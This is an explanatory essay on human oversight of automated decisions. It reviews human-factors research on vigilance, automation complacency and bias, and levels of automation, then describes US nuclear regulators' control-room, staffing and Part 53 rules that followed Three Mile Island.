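# Human oversight of automated decisions: what the law requires and what human-factors research supports

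## Human supervision of automation: terms and main findings

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person whose job is to notice its errors and who can correct or stop it. Laws in many fields require it. Reactor operators watch over automatic protection systems, pilots over autopilots, drivers over lane-keeping software, and officials over programs that recommend who should get a benefit, a visa or bail. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Long before most of those policies existed, engineers and psychologists had begun to measure how well people supervise automation. Their field, human factors research, studies how people perceive, decide and act when working with machines, and how to design machines and jobs to suit them.

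Suppose a benefits office in the European Union, where data protection law restricts decisions about people made by software alone, uses software to score applications for disability support and recommend a grant or a refusal. An officer either confirms each recommendation or overrides it, which means replacing it with a different decision. The officer handles eighty files a day and never learns which confirmed refusals were mistaken. If the software is right nineteen times in twenty, about four recommendations a day are wrong. The legal safeguard works only if the officer can find those four among the seventy-six good ones and override them.

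The officer is usually called a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in an automated system's individual decisions. Most of the early research concerns people such as pilots and reactor operators, whose job is rather different because they watch a continuous process. The research is relevant to the officer too, though not always as directly as lawyers who cite it suppose.

### Dividing the work

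Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a partly automated job the machine does and which people do. The usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951 for the US National Research Council. It lists eleven comparisons between people and machines. Fitts and his colleagues considered people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They considered machines better at responding quickly and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Under this approach, designers give each task to whichever does it better. Later writers nicknamed the approach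 MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Fitts and his colleagues did not include monitoring on the human side of the list, and they warned designers against assuming that people could watch over complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down.

Much oversight law still follows the list's reasoning that, because people have the judgement algorithms lack, a person should be placed alongside the algorithm. In what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", policymakers add a person to make up for a machine's weakness and overlook that the combination has weaknesses of its own. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) had earlier drawn a similar conclusion from five case studies, including railway safety legislation and European data protection law. Lawmakers had responded to each problem by adding a person to the loop or removing one, and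 the value they meant to protect often became more exposed than before.

The Fitts list treats a task as either human or automatic. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank describe ten levels of automation, from fully human to fully automatic. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports to the person afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only when programmed to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person. The benefits officer works at level 5. If the office changed its procedure so that refusals went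 out overnight unless someone objected, the officer would be at level 6, and the office could still say that a human reviewed its decisions.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Hospital software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump, or it might only flag the symptoms and leave the rest to the doctor. At the benefits office, software gathers the records, computes the score and recommends the refusal, so the first three stages are over before the officer opens the file. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted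 Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers of AI decision aids often automate the human analysis in this way without intending to, and leave the decision-maker as a passive supervisor.

### Watching for rare events

Systematic research on monitoring began because British airborne radar observers were missing German submarines in the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War. The longer they had been on watch, the more often they missed the blips on their screens, although they were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

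Mackworth's experiment, published in 1948 as *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, used a blank dial with a pointer that moved one small step every second. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer jumped a double step, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour of the two-hour session, 26% in the second, and 28% in the last. This decline in the detection of rare signals over time on watch is called the vigilance decrement. Later studies found that at least half of the total loss typically comes within the first fifteen minutes.

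The cause of the vigilance decrement is still disputed. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University in Canada, describes the possible explanations using signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes between how well an observer can tell a signal from the background (sensitivity) and how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one (the criterion). Detections can fall because sensitivity drops, the criterion becomes stricter, or the observer stops attending for stretches of time. Early experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory pointed to the criterion, while others from the same year pointed to sensitivity. Recently, researchers have again challenged the evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

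The criterion is the worrying part for a reviewer of algorithmic decisions, because a strict criterion is reasonable when bad decisions are rare. If nearly every decision is fine, a doubtful one is probably fine too. In a 1969 experiment, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied the share of targets between 2% and 36%, and people caught a smaller proportion of the targets when targets were scarce. The officer with four bad files in eighty has a rate of 5%, near the low end of that range.

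Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decrement. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An agency that responds to poor review by reminding staff to review carefully is relying on that same ineffective measure.

Mackworth's clock test is a limited guide to casework. Its signal was brief, whereas an officer can look at a file for as long as they like, and people miss fewer signals when the signals stay visible longer. Results for more complex tasks are mixed. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, the decrement was slight or absent over several hours, though observers still missed signals throughout; in another, with three displays, it began at once. For office work, it is safe to infer that people find rare errors hard to catch, but not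 that every reviewer's performance declines after half an hour.

### Relying on a system that usually works

Mackworth's observers had no automated help. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied people who did. Participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught only about a third of the missed malfunctions when reliability was constant, compared with roughly four in five when it varied. The difference appeared after about twenty minutes.

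This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little when it usually works. People in the experiment became complacent even when the routine's reliability was constant but low, so constancy seems to have mattered more than the level of reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. This sort of complacency appears when other work competes for attention, as it does in most offices.

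In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how people use an automated aid's advice. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that prompted them when something needed action. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew it. On six occasions the aid stayed silent although the gauges showed an event. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, compared with 59% for students with the aid. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an error of omission. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time, making errors of commission. Together, the two kinds of error make up automation bias. The result raises doubts about any law that relies on a reviewer having access to the underlying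 facts, because these students had that access and still made errors.

Another difficulty is the out-of-the-loop problem: people respond more slowly and less well when they must take over from automation they have been monitoring. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system set at one of five levels, from no help to full automation. When the system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide for themselves than people who had worked without it. The delay was smaller at intermediate levels. Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Participants who worked with automation had taken in the information but understood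 it less well, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives little reason to expect training to fix these problems. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither instructions nor working in a team prevented automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to how people divide their attention, which makes them hard to remove by telling people to be more careful. Most of the experiments they reviewed involved cockpits and control panels. Separate experiments have examined whether judges and caseworkers treat an algorithm's advice the same way.

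### Bainbridge's argument

Twelve years before Endsley and Kiris, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the supervisor's job goes wrong. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is five pages of reasoning about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, with no experiment. People in the field still cite it first.

In this account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, which cause trouble in operation, and they cannot automate everything. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that could not be automated, and little support for doing them. Two duties usually remain: to monitor the automatic system, and to take over (or call someone who can) when it fails.

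Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. This skill decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they have less skill and a heavier workload than the situation calls for.

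Taking over also requires knowledge, and Bainbridge distinguished the operator's general knowledge of the plant from knowledge of its current state. Operators gain general knowledge by controlling the process and seeing the results. They retain little of what they hear in a classroom and are slow to recall what they seldom use. Bainbridge noted that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once controlled the process by hand, which their successors would never have done. Knowledge of the current state takes time to build. Operators of manual plants used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

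The operator's remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited Mackworth to argue that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the task impossible for a more basic reason. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

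"Impossible" is too strong for the evidence on vigilance, since Mackworth's observers still detected more than 70% of double steps at the end of two hours. The argument about standards does not depend on Mackworth's results, and it applies almost unchanged to the benefits office. An officer who suspects that the software weighs medical evidence better than officers do has little reason to overrule it.

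Bainbridge also discussed possible remedies and their limits. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period every shift or practise on simulators, but simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down. Where failures develop within seconds, only automatic protection is fast enough, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Alarms need analysis and ranking, because a mass of flashing lights confuses people, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even where these are not technically the best. Adding computer failures to keep people alert would be a mistake, because people would stop trusting the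 system. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) identifies an irony in Bainbridge's own discipline: human factors engineers use training, procedures and design to try to suppress variation in how people work, but none of these would function without people's ability to adapt.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

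If Bainbridge was right, more automation should help while things go well and hurt when the automation fails. Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over later stages of the task. Since few of the original papers reported effect sizes, they ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

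Routine performance improved with the degree of automation (an average tau of 0.51). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, they performed worse the more automation they had been using (−0.34). Situation awareness (−0.29) and workload (−0.24) also fell as automation increased, but less consistently. Wickens called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

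The damage was greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that covered both stages, tau for routine performance rose to 0.68 and tau for performance after a breakdown dropped to −0.90. The second figure rests on at most three studies, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) still offers some support from a simulated combat task. The computer found and identified the target, and pilots who kept the final decision to release a weapon responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. For the benefits office, this suggests that software that assembles and checks the evidence is safer to supervise than software that proposes the refusal.

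The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for professionals in a real control room. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they reported on licensed reactor crews in a full-plant simulator. The crews ran tests on the pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, and a valve stuck open during the tests. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, while workload and the handling of the fault did not change.

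*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) discusses this result alongside three other simulator studies that also raised problems for the theory. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without worsening performance when something failed, although most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and each worked alone. In another, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power while the researchers looked for moments when crews had lost track of what was happening. They found 17 probable cases, but closer analysis did not show the expected drop in performance. The third study raised the most serious problem for the theory. The researchers tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios and found that almost any classification was possible, depending on what they counted. Jamieson and Skraaning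 concluded that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that results from simple tasks cannot be combined to predict how complex systems will behave.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, answered in 2020 with five objections ("DOA" is the degree of automation):

- The valve failed, not the procedure system. The trade-off concerns failures of the automation itself.
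- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings were important, not what the readings were at the time.
- Operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning played this down.
- With eight crews, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference.
- It included no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off either way.

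In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each point and kept their conclusion. They answered the point about sample size well by adding data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis ample statistical power. They again found no effect on response time or task performance.

For oversight law, the objection about the valve matters most. A stuck valve is a fault in the world that the automation helps people manage, so it is unsurprising that better help does no harm. A reviewer of algorithmic decisions must deal with recommendations that are themselves wrong, and Jamieson and Skraaning's study of reactor crews offers little evidence about that. They do have a fair reply for reactors, since the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure and operators meet such faults in practice. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, lend them some support from another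 complex control task. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. The trade-off is therefore well supported in the laboratory but unproven among trained crews with good displays. Wickens and his colleagues themselves call it an open issue whether the trade-off extends to real work settings.

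### What a supervisor needs

Both sides of that dispute would accept that how well supervision works depends a good deal on the design of the job. The research suggests that supervision needs time, information, authority, skill, a tolerable workload and feedback on errors.

A supervisor needs enough time to understand the situation as well as to react. Bainbridge's operators needed a quarter of an hour or more to build up a picture of the plant, and a person who has been out of the loop starts out knowing less. A quota can leave an official reviewing files with as little time per decision as an emergency would.

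A supervisor needs information from sources other than the automation, such as the gauges Skitka's students had, and also needs to see what the automation is doing. According to NASA training material, the trade-off is real, but transparency can reduce it by supporting situation awareness. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) goes further, arguing that the main job of human factors is to make the interface convey the automation's state and behaviour, including when it works as designed and the outcome is still unsafe. Skitka's results are a reminder that people can have the right information on the screen and not look at it.

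The experiments provide almost no evidence about authority, because participants could always act as they saw fit. The case for requiring authority rests more on the meaning of oversight than on any measurement. A person at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale learns of an action after it has happened and can at best undo it. A person who may override the system but must justify every override to a manager, and never has to justify a confirmation, has less authority than the rule suggests. Supervisors without real authority could easily become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls moral crumple zones, people who are blamed when a system fails although they had little control over it.

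Skill is the condition that automation itself weakens. The person has to be able to do the task, or at least judge it, without help from the system, which takes regular practice on real or simulated cases. For the benefits officer, this would mean deciding some applications without seeing a recommendation.

People monitor poorly when they have too much or too little to do. Parasuraman and his colleagues found complacency when other tasks competed with monitoring, and Mackworth found that people missed signals when they had nothing else to do. Checking a computer's output also adds to the workload. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

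Feedback on errors is easy to give in a simulator, where the experimenter knows the right answer. It reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, and Bainbridge argues that without it a person never builds up the knowledge needed to judge the process. Administrative work often lacks this feedback. A wrongly refused applicant may appeal to a different body or give up, and in either case the officer who confirmed the refusal doesn't learn of the error.

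## Nuclear reactor control rooms in the United States

Few regulators have written as much human factors research into law as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States. It regulates what reactor operators see, how many are on shift, how they qualify and how long they may work. Most of these rules stem from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

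### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down. Up to this point the automation had worked as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and twenty-two minutes.

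The control panel's lamp for this valve was lit while the solenoid that opened the valve had power, but nothing on the panel showed the valve's position. When the power stopped on schedule, the lamp went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

Operators also had no instrument that measured the water level over the core. They inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. In most leaks, that level falls as the circuit loses water. This leak was at the top of the pressurizer. Water surged up towards the opening, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed in more, so the pressurizer level rose while the reactor was losing water.

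Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure. Because the valve appeared to be closed and the pressurizer level was rising, they reasonably concluded that the system held too much water. Within five minutes of the first fault, they had stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the other.

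Some readings indicated that the valve was open. The pipe leading from it was hot, but the operators expected that because the valve had been leaking for weeks. Pressure was rising in the tank that collected the discharge, but the gauge was behind the main panel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest, and the printer logging them eventually fell more than two hours behind. The leak ended when the crew closed a backup valve, but about half the core melted.

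Later that year, a presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny reported in *The Need for Change* that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident by cutting off the emergency water. It put much of the responsibility on their training, their procedures and the control room. Their training simulator could not reproduce a pressurizer level that rose while pressure fell. The commission also found that in 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the supplier of both reactors, urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent no new instructions by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island thirteen months later.

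The crew in this accident lacked situation awareness because the panel made the wrong account of the plant the easiest one to believe. Complacency is a poor explanation, since the crew worked hard and were sceptical of an automatic system that turned out to be right.

### The rules that followed

The NRC's response included a list of requirements, now in section 50.34(f) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Before committing to build control room panels, an applicant must submit for review a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles" (10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii)). The rule first applied to a few plants awaiting construction permits in 1982, and the NRC later extended it to new designs.

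Other items on the list address specific faults at Three Mile Island. Control rooms must have a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, an unambiguous indication that the core is not getting enough cooling, and a console that displays the main safety readings together. These items are easier to inspect than the general duty in (f)(2)(iii), which is vaguer. But the general duty can cover faults that no accident has yet exposed, and what it requires changes as human-factors knowledge develops.

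Section 50.54(m) sets the minimum crew for each shift in a table that covers up to three reactors. A site with one operating reactor must have two senior operators, who may direct others, and two operators. A site with two operating reactors run from one control room must have two senior operators and three operators. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and each fuelled reactor must have a licensed person at its controls at all times.

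Part 55 governs the licensing and training of operators. Each operator holds a personal six-year licence and must pass a written examination and an operating test that includes work on a simulator. Candidates must also have used the controls to change the reactor's power at least five times. Once licensed, operators follow a continuing training programme, with an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep a licence active, they must stand a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Few other bodies of oversight law do this much to prevent skills from decaying. Bainbridge proposed much the same remedy, but noted that simulators leave out faults nobody has foreseen.

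Part 26, as revised in 2008, limits operators' working hours to reduce fatigue. Operators may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and normally need a ten-hour break between shifts. Their average hours over several weeks are also limited, and a plant may waive the caps only in narrow circumstances. Tired people make more mistakes, but these rules do little about the vigilance decrement, which can set in long before a twelve-hour shift ends. Control rooms rely on alarms to address that problem, so the quality of the alarms matters a great deal.

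### How the NRC reviews a control room

The NRC would find it hard to enforce "state-of-the-art human factor principles" without a method for reviewing designs. It uses NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (third revision, 2012), which holds that reviewers should examine the process that produced a control room as well as the finished panels. The document divides that process into twelve elements, which the stuck valve at Three Mile Island can help illustrate.

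The applicant first sets up a human factors team with enough authority to change the design. The team then reviews operating experience from similar plants. A team doing this review in 1978 should have found the incident at Davis-Besse.

The next steps are functional requirements analysis and function allocation. The team lists the functions that keep the plant safe, such as keeping the core covered with water, and works out what each one needs. It then allocates each function to people, automation, passive features such as gravity, or some combination, and records why. The Fitts list is one basis for these decisions, but under NUREG-0711 the allocation must also account for the work that automation creates, which is monitoring the automatic system and taking over if it fails. In the example, automatic pumps supply the water, and the operators must be able to tell whether the pumps are needed.

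Task analysis turns each human duty into detailed requirements. For each task, the team works out what information and controls the person needs, how much time is available, how much else is going on and whom the person must talk to. For example, an operator deciding whether to stop the emergency pumps needs to know how much water is in the reactor, and a task analysis would have shown that no instrument provided this information.

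The applicant uses the results in the staffing and qualifications element to show that the crew is large enough and has the right skills. In a separate element, the applicant identifies the important human actions, meaning those that the safety analysis depends on or that the plant's risk assessment ranks highly, so that they get extra attention in all later steps. The team designs the displays and controls, writes the procedures and develops the training only after this work is done.

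In the next stage, verification, reviewers check that every display and control identified by the task analysis exists, that there are no unnecessary ones, and that each follows accepted guidelines. The NRC's own guidelines are in NUREG-0700, first issued in 1981 so that existing plants could review their control rooms. One of its oldest principles, which the lamp at Three Mile Island would have failed, is that a display should show the actual state of equipment. A display that shows only the command sent to the equipment should be labelled accordingly.

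The automation chapter in the 2020 revision of NUREG-0700 recommends that operators be able to see the automation's goal, progress and mode, and whether it is working properly. The interface should show whether a person or the machine has control, and should alert the operator to a failure in time to respond. Like NUREG-0711, the guidelines do not bind applicants, who can justify a different approach.

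The last large step is the operator validation test, which NUREG-0711 calls integrated system validation. Complete crews work with the finished design in a high-fidelity simulator. The participants should resemble the plant's future operators and should not have helped to design the system. The scenarios cover normal operation, accidents, the important human actions, and failures of instruments and automation, and some use the smallest crew the applicant proposes. Testers measure how the plant behaves, whether the crew completes its tasks, how much it knows about the plant's state, and how heavy its workload is. The applicant must set the pass-or-fail criteria in advance. If a crew fails one, the applicant must find out why, correct the design and test again where necessary. After that, the applicant checks that the plant as built matches the design it tested, and the operating company keeps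 monitoring performance.

Such a test has an advantage over most laboratory work on automation because it uses trained people, the real interface and realistic faults. But the sample is usually small, since few organisations can spare many complete crews. A passing result therefore shows that some crews managed some difficult scenarios, and is only weak evidence of how often crews in general would fail. Wickens and colleagues' objection to an experiment with eight crews applies at least as strongly to a licensing test.

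### NuScale and the number of operators

NuScale Power made the most demanding use of this method. Its design, which the NRC certified in 2023, places up to twelve small reactors, called modules, in a shared pool of water, with one control room for all of them. Under section 50.54(m), every fuelled reactor needs a licensed person at its controls, so a full plant would have needed twelve people just at the controls. NuScale asked for a crew of six licensed operators, three of them senior operators.

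NuScale argued that because its design allocates so few safety functions to people, staffing should depend on the workload of running the plant and not on the number of reactors. If a module loses power, it shuts down and transfers its heat to the pool by natural circulation, without pumps. For at least the first 72 hours, none of the accidents that the design must withstand requires an operator to act.

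NuScale then had to show that a small crew could cope with that workload. It built a simulator of the twelve-module control room and put crews through scenarios it chose for their difficulty, including simultaneous and successive faults on several modules. The tests measured task performance, workload and situation awareness. The NRC reviewed the methods and results and accepted the six-person crew as an alternative to the staffing table.

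After more simulator trials, NuScale went further and proposed three licensed operators, two of them senior operators, for up to twelve modules. The NRC approved this in 2021. The same change removed the shift technical advisor, a post the NRC had created after Three Mile Island to help crews recognise and diagnose abnormal conditions. Its removal shows how far the regulator accepted the argument that the plant's design justified a smaller crew.

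The case is good evidence that a regulator can replace a fixed staffing number with a test, but weaker evidence that three people are enough to run twelve reactors. The crews worked on a simulator of a plant that had not been built, in scenarios written by people who knew the design. A simulator also poorly reproduces the thousands of uneventful hours when attention lapses.

### Part 53: staffing to fit the design

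NuScale needed an exemption because the old rules assumed a large reactor cooled by ordinary water. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a licensing framework for any reactor technology, and the result is 10 CFR Part 53. The final rule was published on March 30, 2026 (NRC, 2026) and took effect on April 29 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*). Applicants may still choose the older licensing routes.

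Part 53 has no equivalent of the staffing table. Under section 53.730, each applicant must describe its concept of operations (who runs the plant, from where and how), submit a functional requirements analysis and function allocation, and propose a staffing plan with the number, positions and qualifications of its licensed operators. The plant must follow the staffing plan once the NRC approves it. Applicants must still use state-of-the-art human factors engineering.

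Function allocation has moved from guidance into law. Industry commenters objected that this would lock in today's methods and that the NRC would need a new rule each time methods improved. They wanted the rule to require only a human factors programme, as Part 50 does. The NRC refused because its staff cannot assume they know how operators will interact with the systems at a new kind of plant, as they can at existing plants, which all run in much the same way. Without the function allocation, the staff would have no basis for judging whether the proposed crew was large enough.

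Another commenter called the section illegal, unbounded and without discernible criteria for success, and eventually asked the NRC to delete it, arguing that reviewing the interface between operator and machine would be enough. In reply, the NRC gave the example of some designers who plan to combine the operator's job with other work around the site. A reviewer who looked only at the alarm display might find it excellent and miss that an operator working elsewhere in the plant could not hear the alarm.

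The NRC has the stronger argument in that exchange, but the complaint about criteria is more convincing. The rule contains only general standards, and the NRC accepts that it cannot write specific ones for designs it has not seen. It refers instead to its staff guidance, which is not binding and is easier to change than a rule. The operator validation test is also a matter of guidance. When the NRC asked whether to regulate the use of simulators for human factors testing or leave it to guidance, a commenter preferred guidance, and the NRC agreed.

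The NRC accepted some of industry's objections. The draft would have made applicants state how many people they needed for maintenance and equipment checks, and the NRC dropped the requirement to give numbers. It also rejected a commenter's proposal that one person on every shift have authority over all operations. The commenter argued that the causes of early major accidents showed the need for this, but the NRC considered it too restrictive and said it would look at roles and responsibilities within the human factors review.

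A reduced version of the shift technical advisor role remains. Operators must have access to someone with engineering expertise and a four-year technical degree for situations that neither training nor procedures cover. Industry commenters wanted to drop the degree requirement, arguing that the training introduced after Three Mile Island was a better foundation for critical thinking. The NRC kept it, citing its 1989 policy that understanding a novel incident requires knowledge of scientific and engineering fundamentals. But the expert need not be on shift or on site. For a remote expert, the NRC will assess how long it takes to answer a request for help, but not how long the expert needs to understand the state of the plant.

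Part 53 also makes operator examinations more flexible. The NRC administers and grades every initial examination under Part 55, but a plant under Part 53 can administer and grade its own within a programme the agency has approved. The plant can also decide how many control manipulations its candidates need. One commenter wanted to let companies certify their own operators. The NRC answered that this would be unlawful because the Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to set uniform conditions for licensing operators.

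Commenters also asked the NRC to delete the word "promptly" from the requirement to correct simulator faults. The agency kept it because operators trained on a faulty simulator may respond wrongly when the real plant behaves differently. Mistaken responses of this kind were part of the problem in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

### Plants that need no operator to contain an accident

The greatest departure from the older rules is a new class of plant, which Part 53 calls a self-reliant-mitigation facility. Its safety case does not depend on anyone doing anything. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the online text of section 53.800, sets five criteria, all of which the design must meet:

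1. The plant meets the safety performance criteria without relying on human action to mitigate an event.
2. The risk assessment shows that the plant meets the criteria for every event analysed, again without human action.
3. The function allocation shows that no function required for safety relies on a credited human action, meaning one that the safety analysis counts on.
4. The plant responds to events using only features that credible human errors cannot disable, whether people do the wrong thing or fail to do the right one. Equipment failures must not credibly require manual operation either.
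5. The plant needs no important human action to have adequate defence in depth, the principle that several layers of protection should stand between a fault and a release of radiation.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding, and it addresses what happened at Three Mile Island. The emergency pumps there started automatically, but automatic systems can't protect a plant if an operator switches them off. Under section 53.800, a plant does not qualify if its crew could credibly defeat its protection in this way.

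One commenter asked the NRC to list "digital software/controls" among the acceptable means of meeting the fourth criterion, alongside inherent characteristics and engineered protections against human failure. The NRC declined to make software an accepted means in itself because it wanted highly robust protection against human error. It still allows automation to contribute, and in another response it let applicants decide whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method.

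Industry commenters also asked for a time limit. They argued that if a plant could go 72 hours without operator action, anything operators did afterwards should be treated as supplementary, and that few designs would qualify without such a limit. The NRC declined to set one because the plant has to reach a defined end state with no credited human action, and a fixed number of hours would not show that it had. The NRC did relax the fifth criterion after a commenter pointed out that the draft seemed to require every layer of defence to be independent of people, which would have been excessive and probably impractical. Operators may now contribute to defence in depth as long as the plant does not need them to.

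These plants still have operators, who hold a general licence. The rule grants the licence to anyone who is employed in the job and has completed the plant's approved training and examination, so operators do not apply to the NRC or receive a letter from it. The plant reports the operators' names once a year. The only medical requirements are the ordinary fitness-for-duty rules and some additions to them. The NRC approves the examination programme but does not review each examination. These operators can also keep up their proficiency on a simulator, which operators at other Part 53 plants are not allowed to do. The NRC estimated the saving under the proposed rule at about $2 million for one facility.

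One commenter thought the simulator requirements too burdensome for operators who had no safety function. Another wanted these operators to hold the same kind of licence as other reactor operators and meet similar medical standards. The NRC told both, in essence, that these operators need less oversight because they have minimal effect on safety, but that the agency must still approve their training and verify their knowledge through examinations because they handle a reactor's controls.

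The draft of Part 53 required that operators at self-reliant plants be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they were. It had no such requirement for other plants, whose operators might also be off site. After a commenter pointed out this gap, the NRC extended the requirement to those plants. Part 53 therefore gives operators at every plant the authority to shut down the reactor, even at plants where they should never need to use it.

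### Remote operation and the next round of rules

Part 53 does not rule out operators working far from their reactors. Industry commenters wanted to run several plants from a central control facility. The NRC told them that nothing in the rule requires the plants on an operator's licence to share a site, and it changed the wording to allow a licence to cover more than one plant. All the plants must belong to the same employer, because training and procedures differ between companies. The NRC rejected a general licence that would let an operator work wherever a particular reactor model runs. Another comment complained that the rules focused too much on operators and ignored how automated future reactors would be. The NRC answered that the key question is whether the plant relies on the operator for safety, and that the degree of autonomy does not determine the answer.

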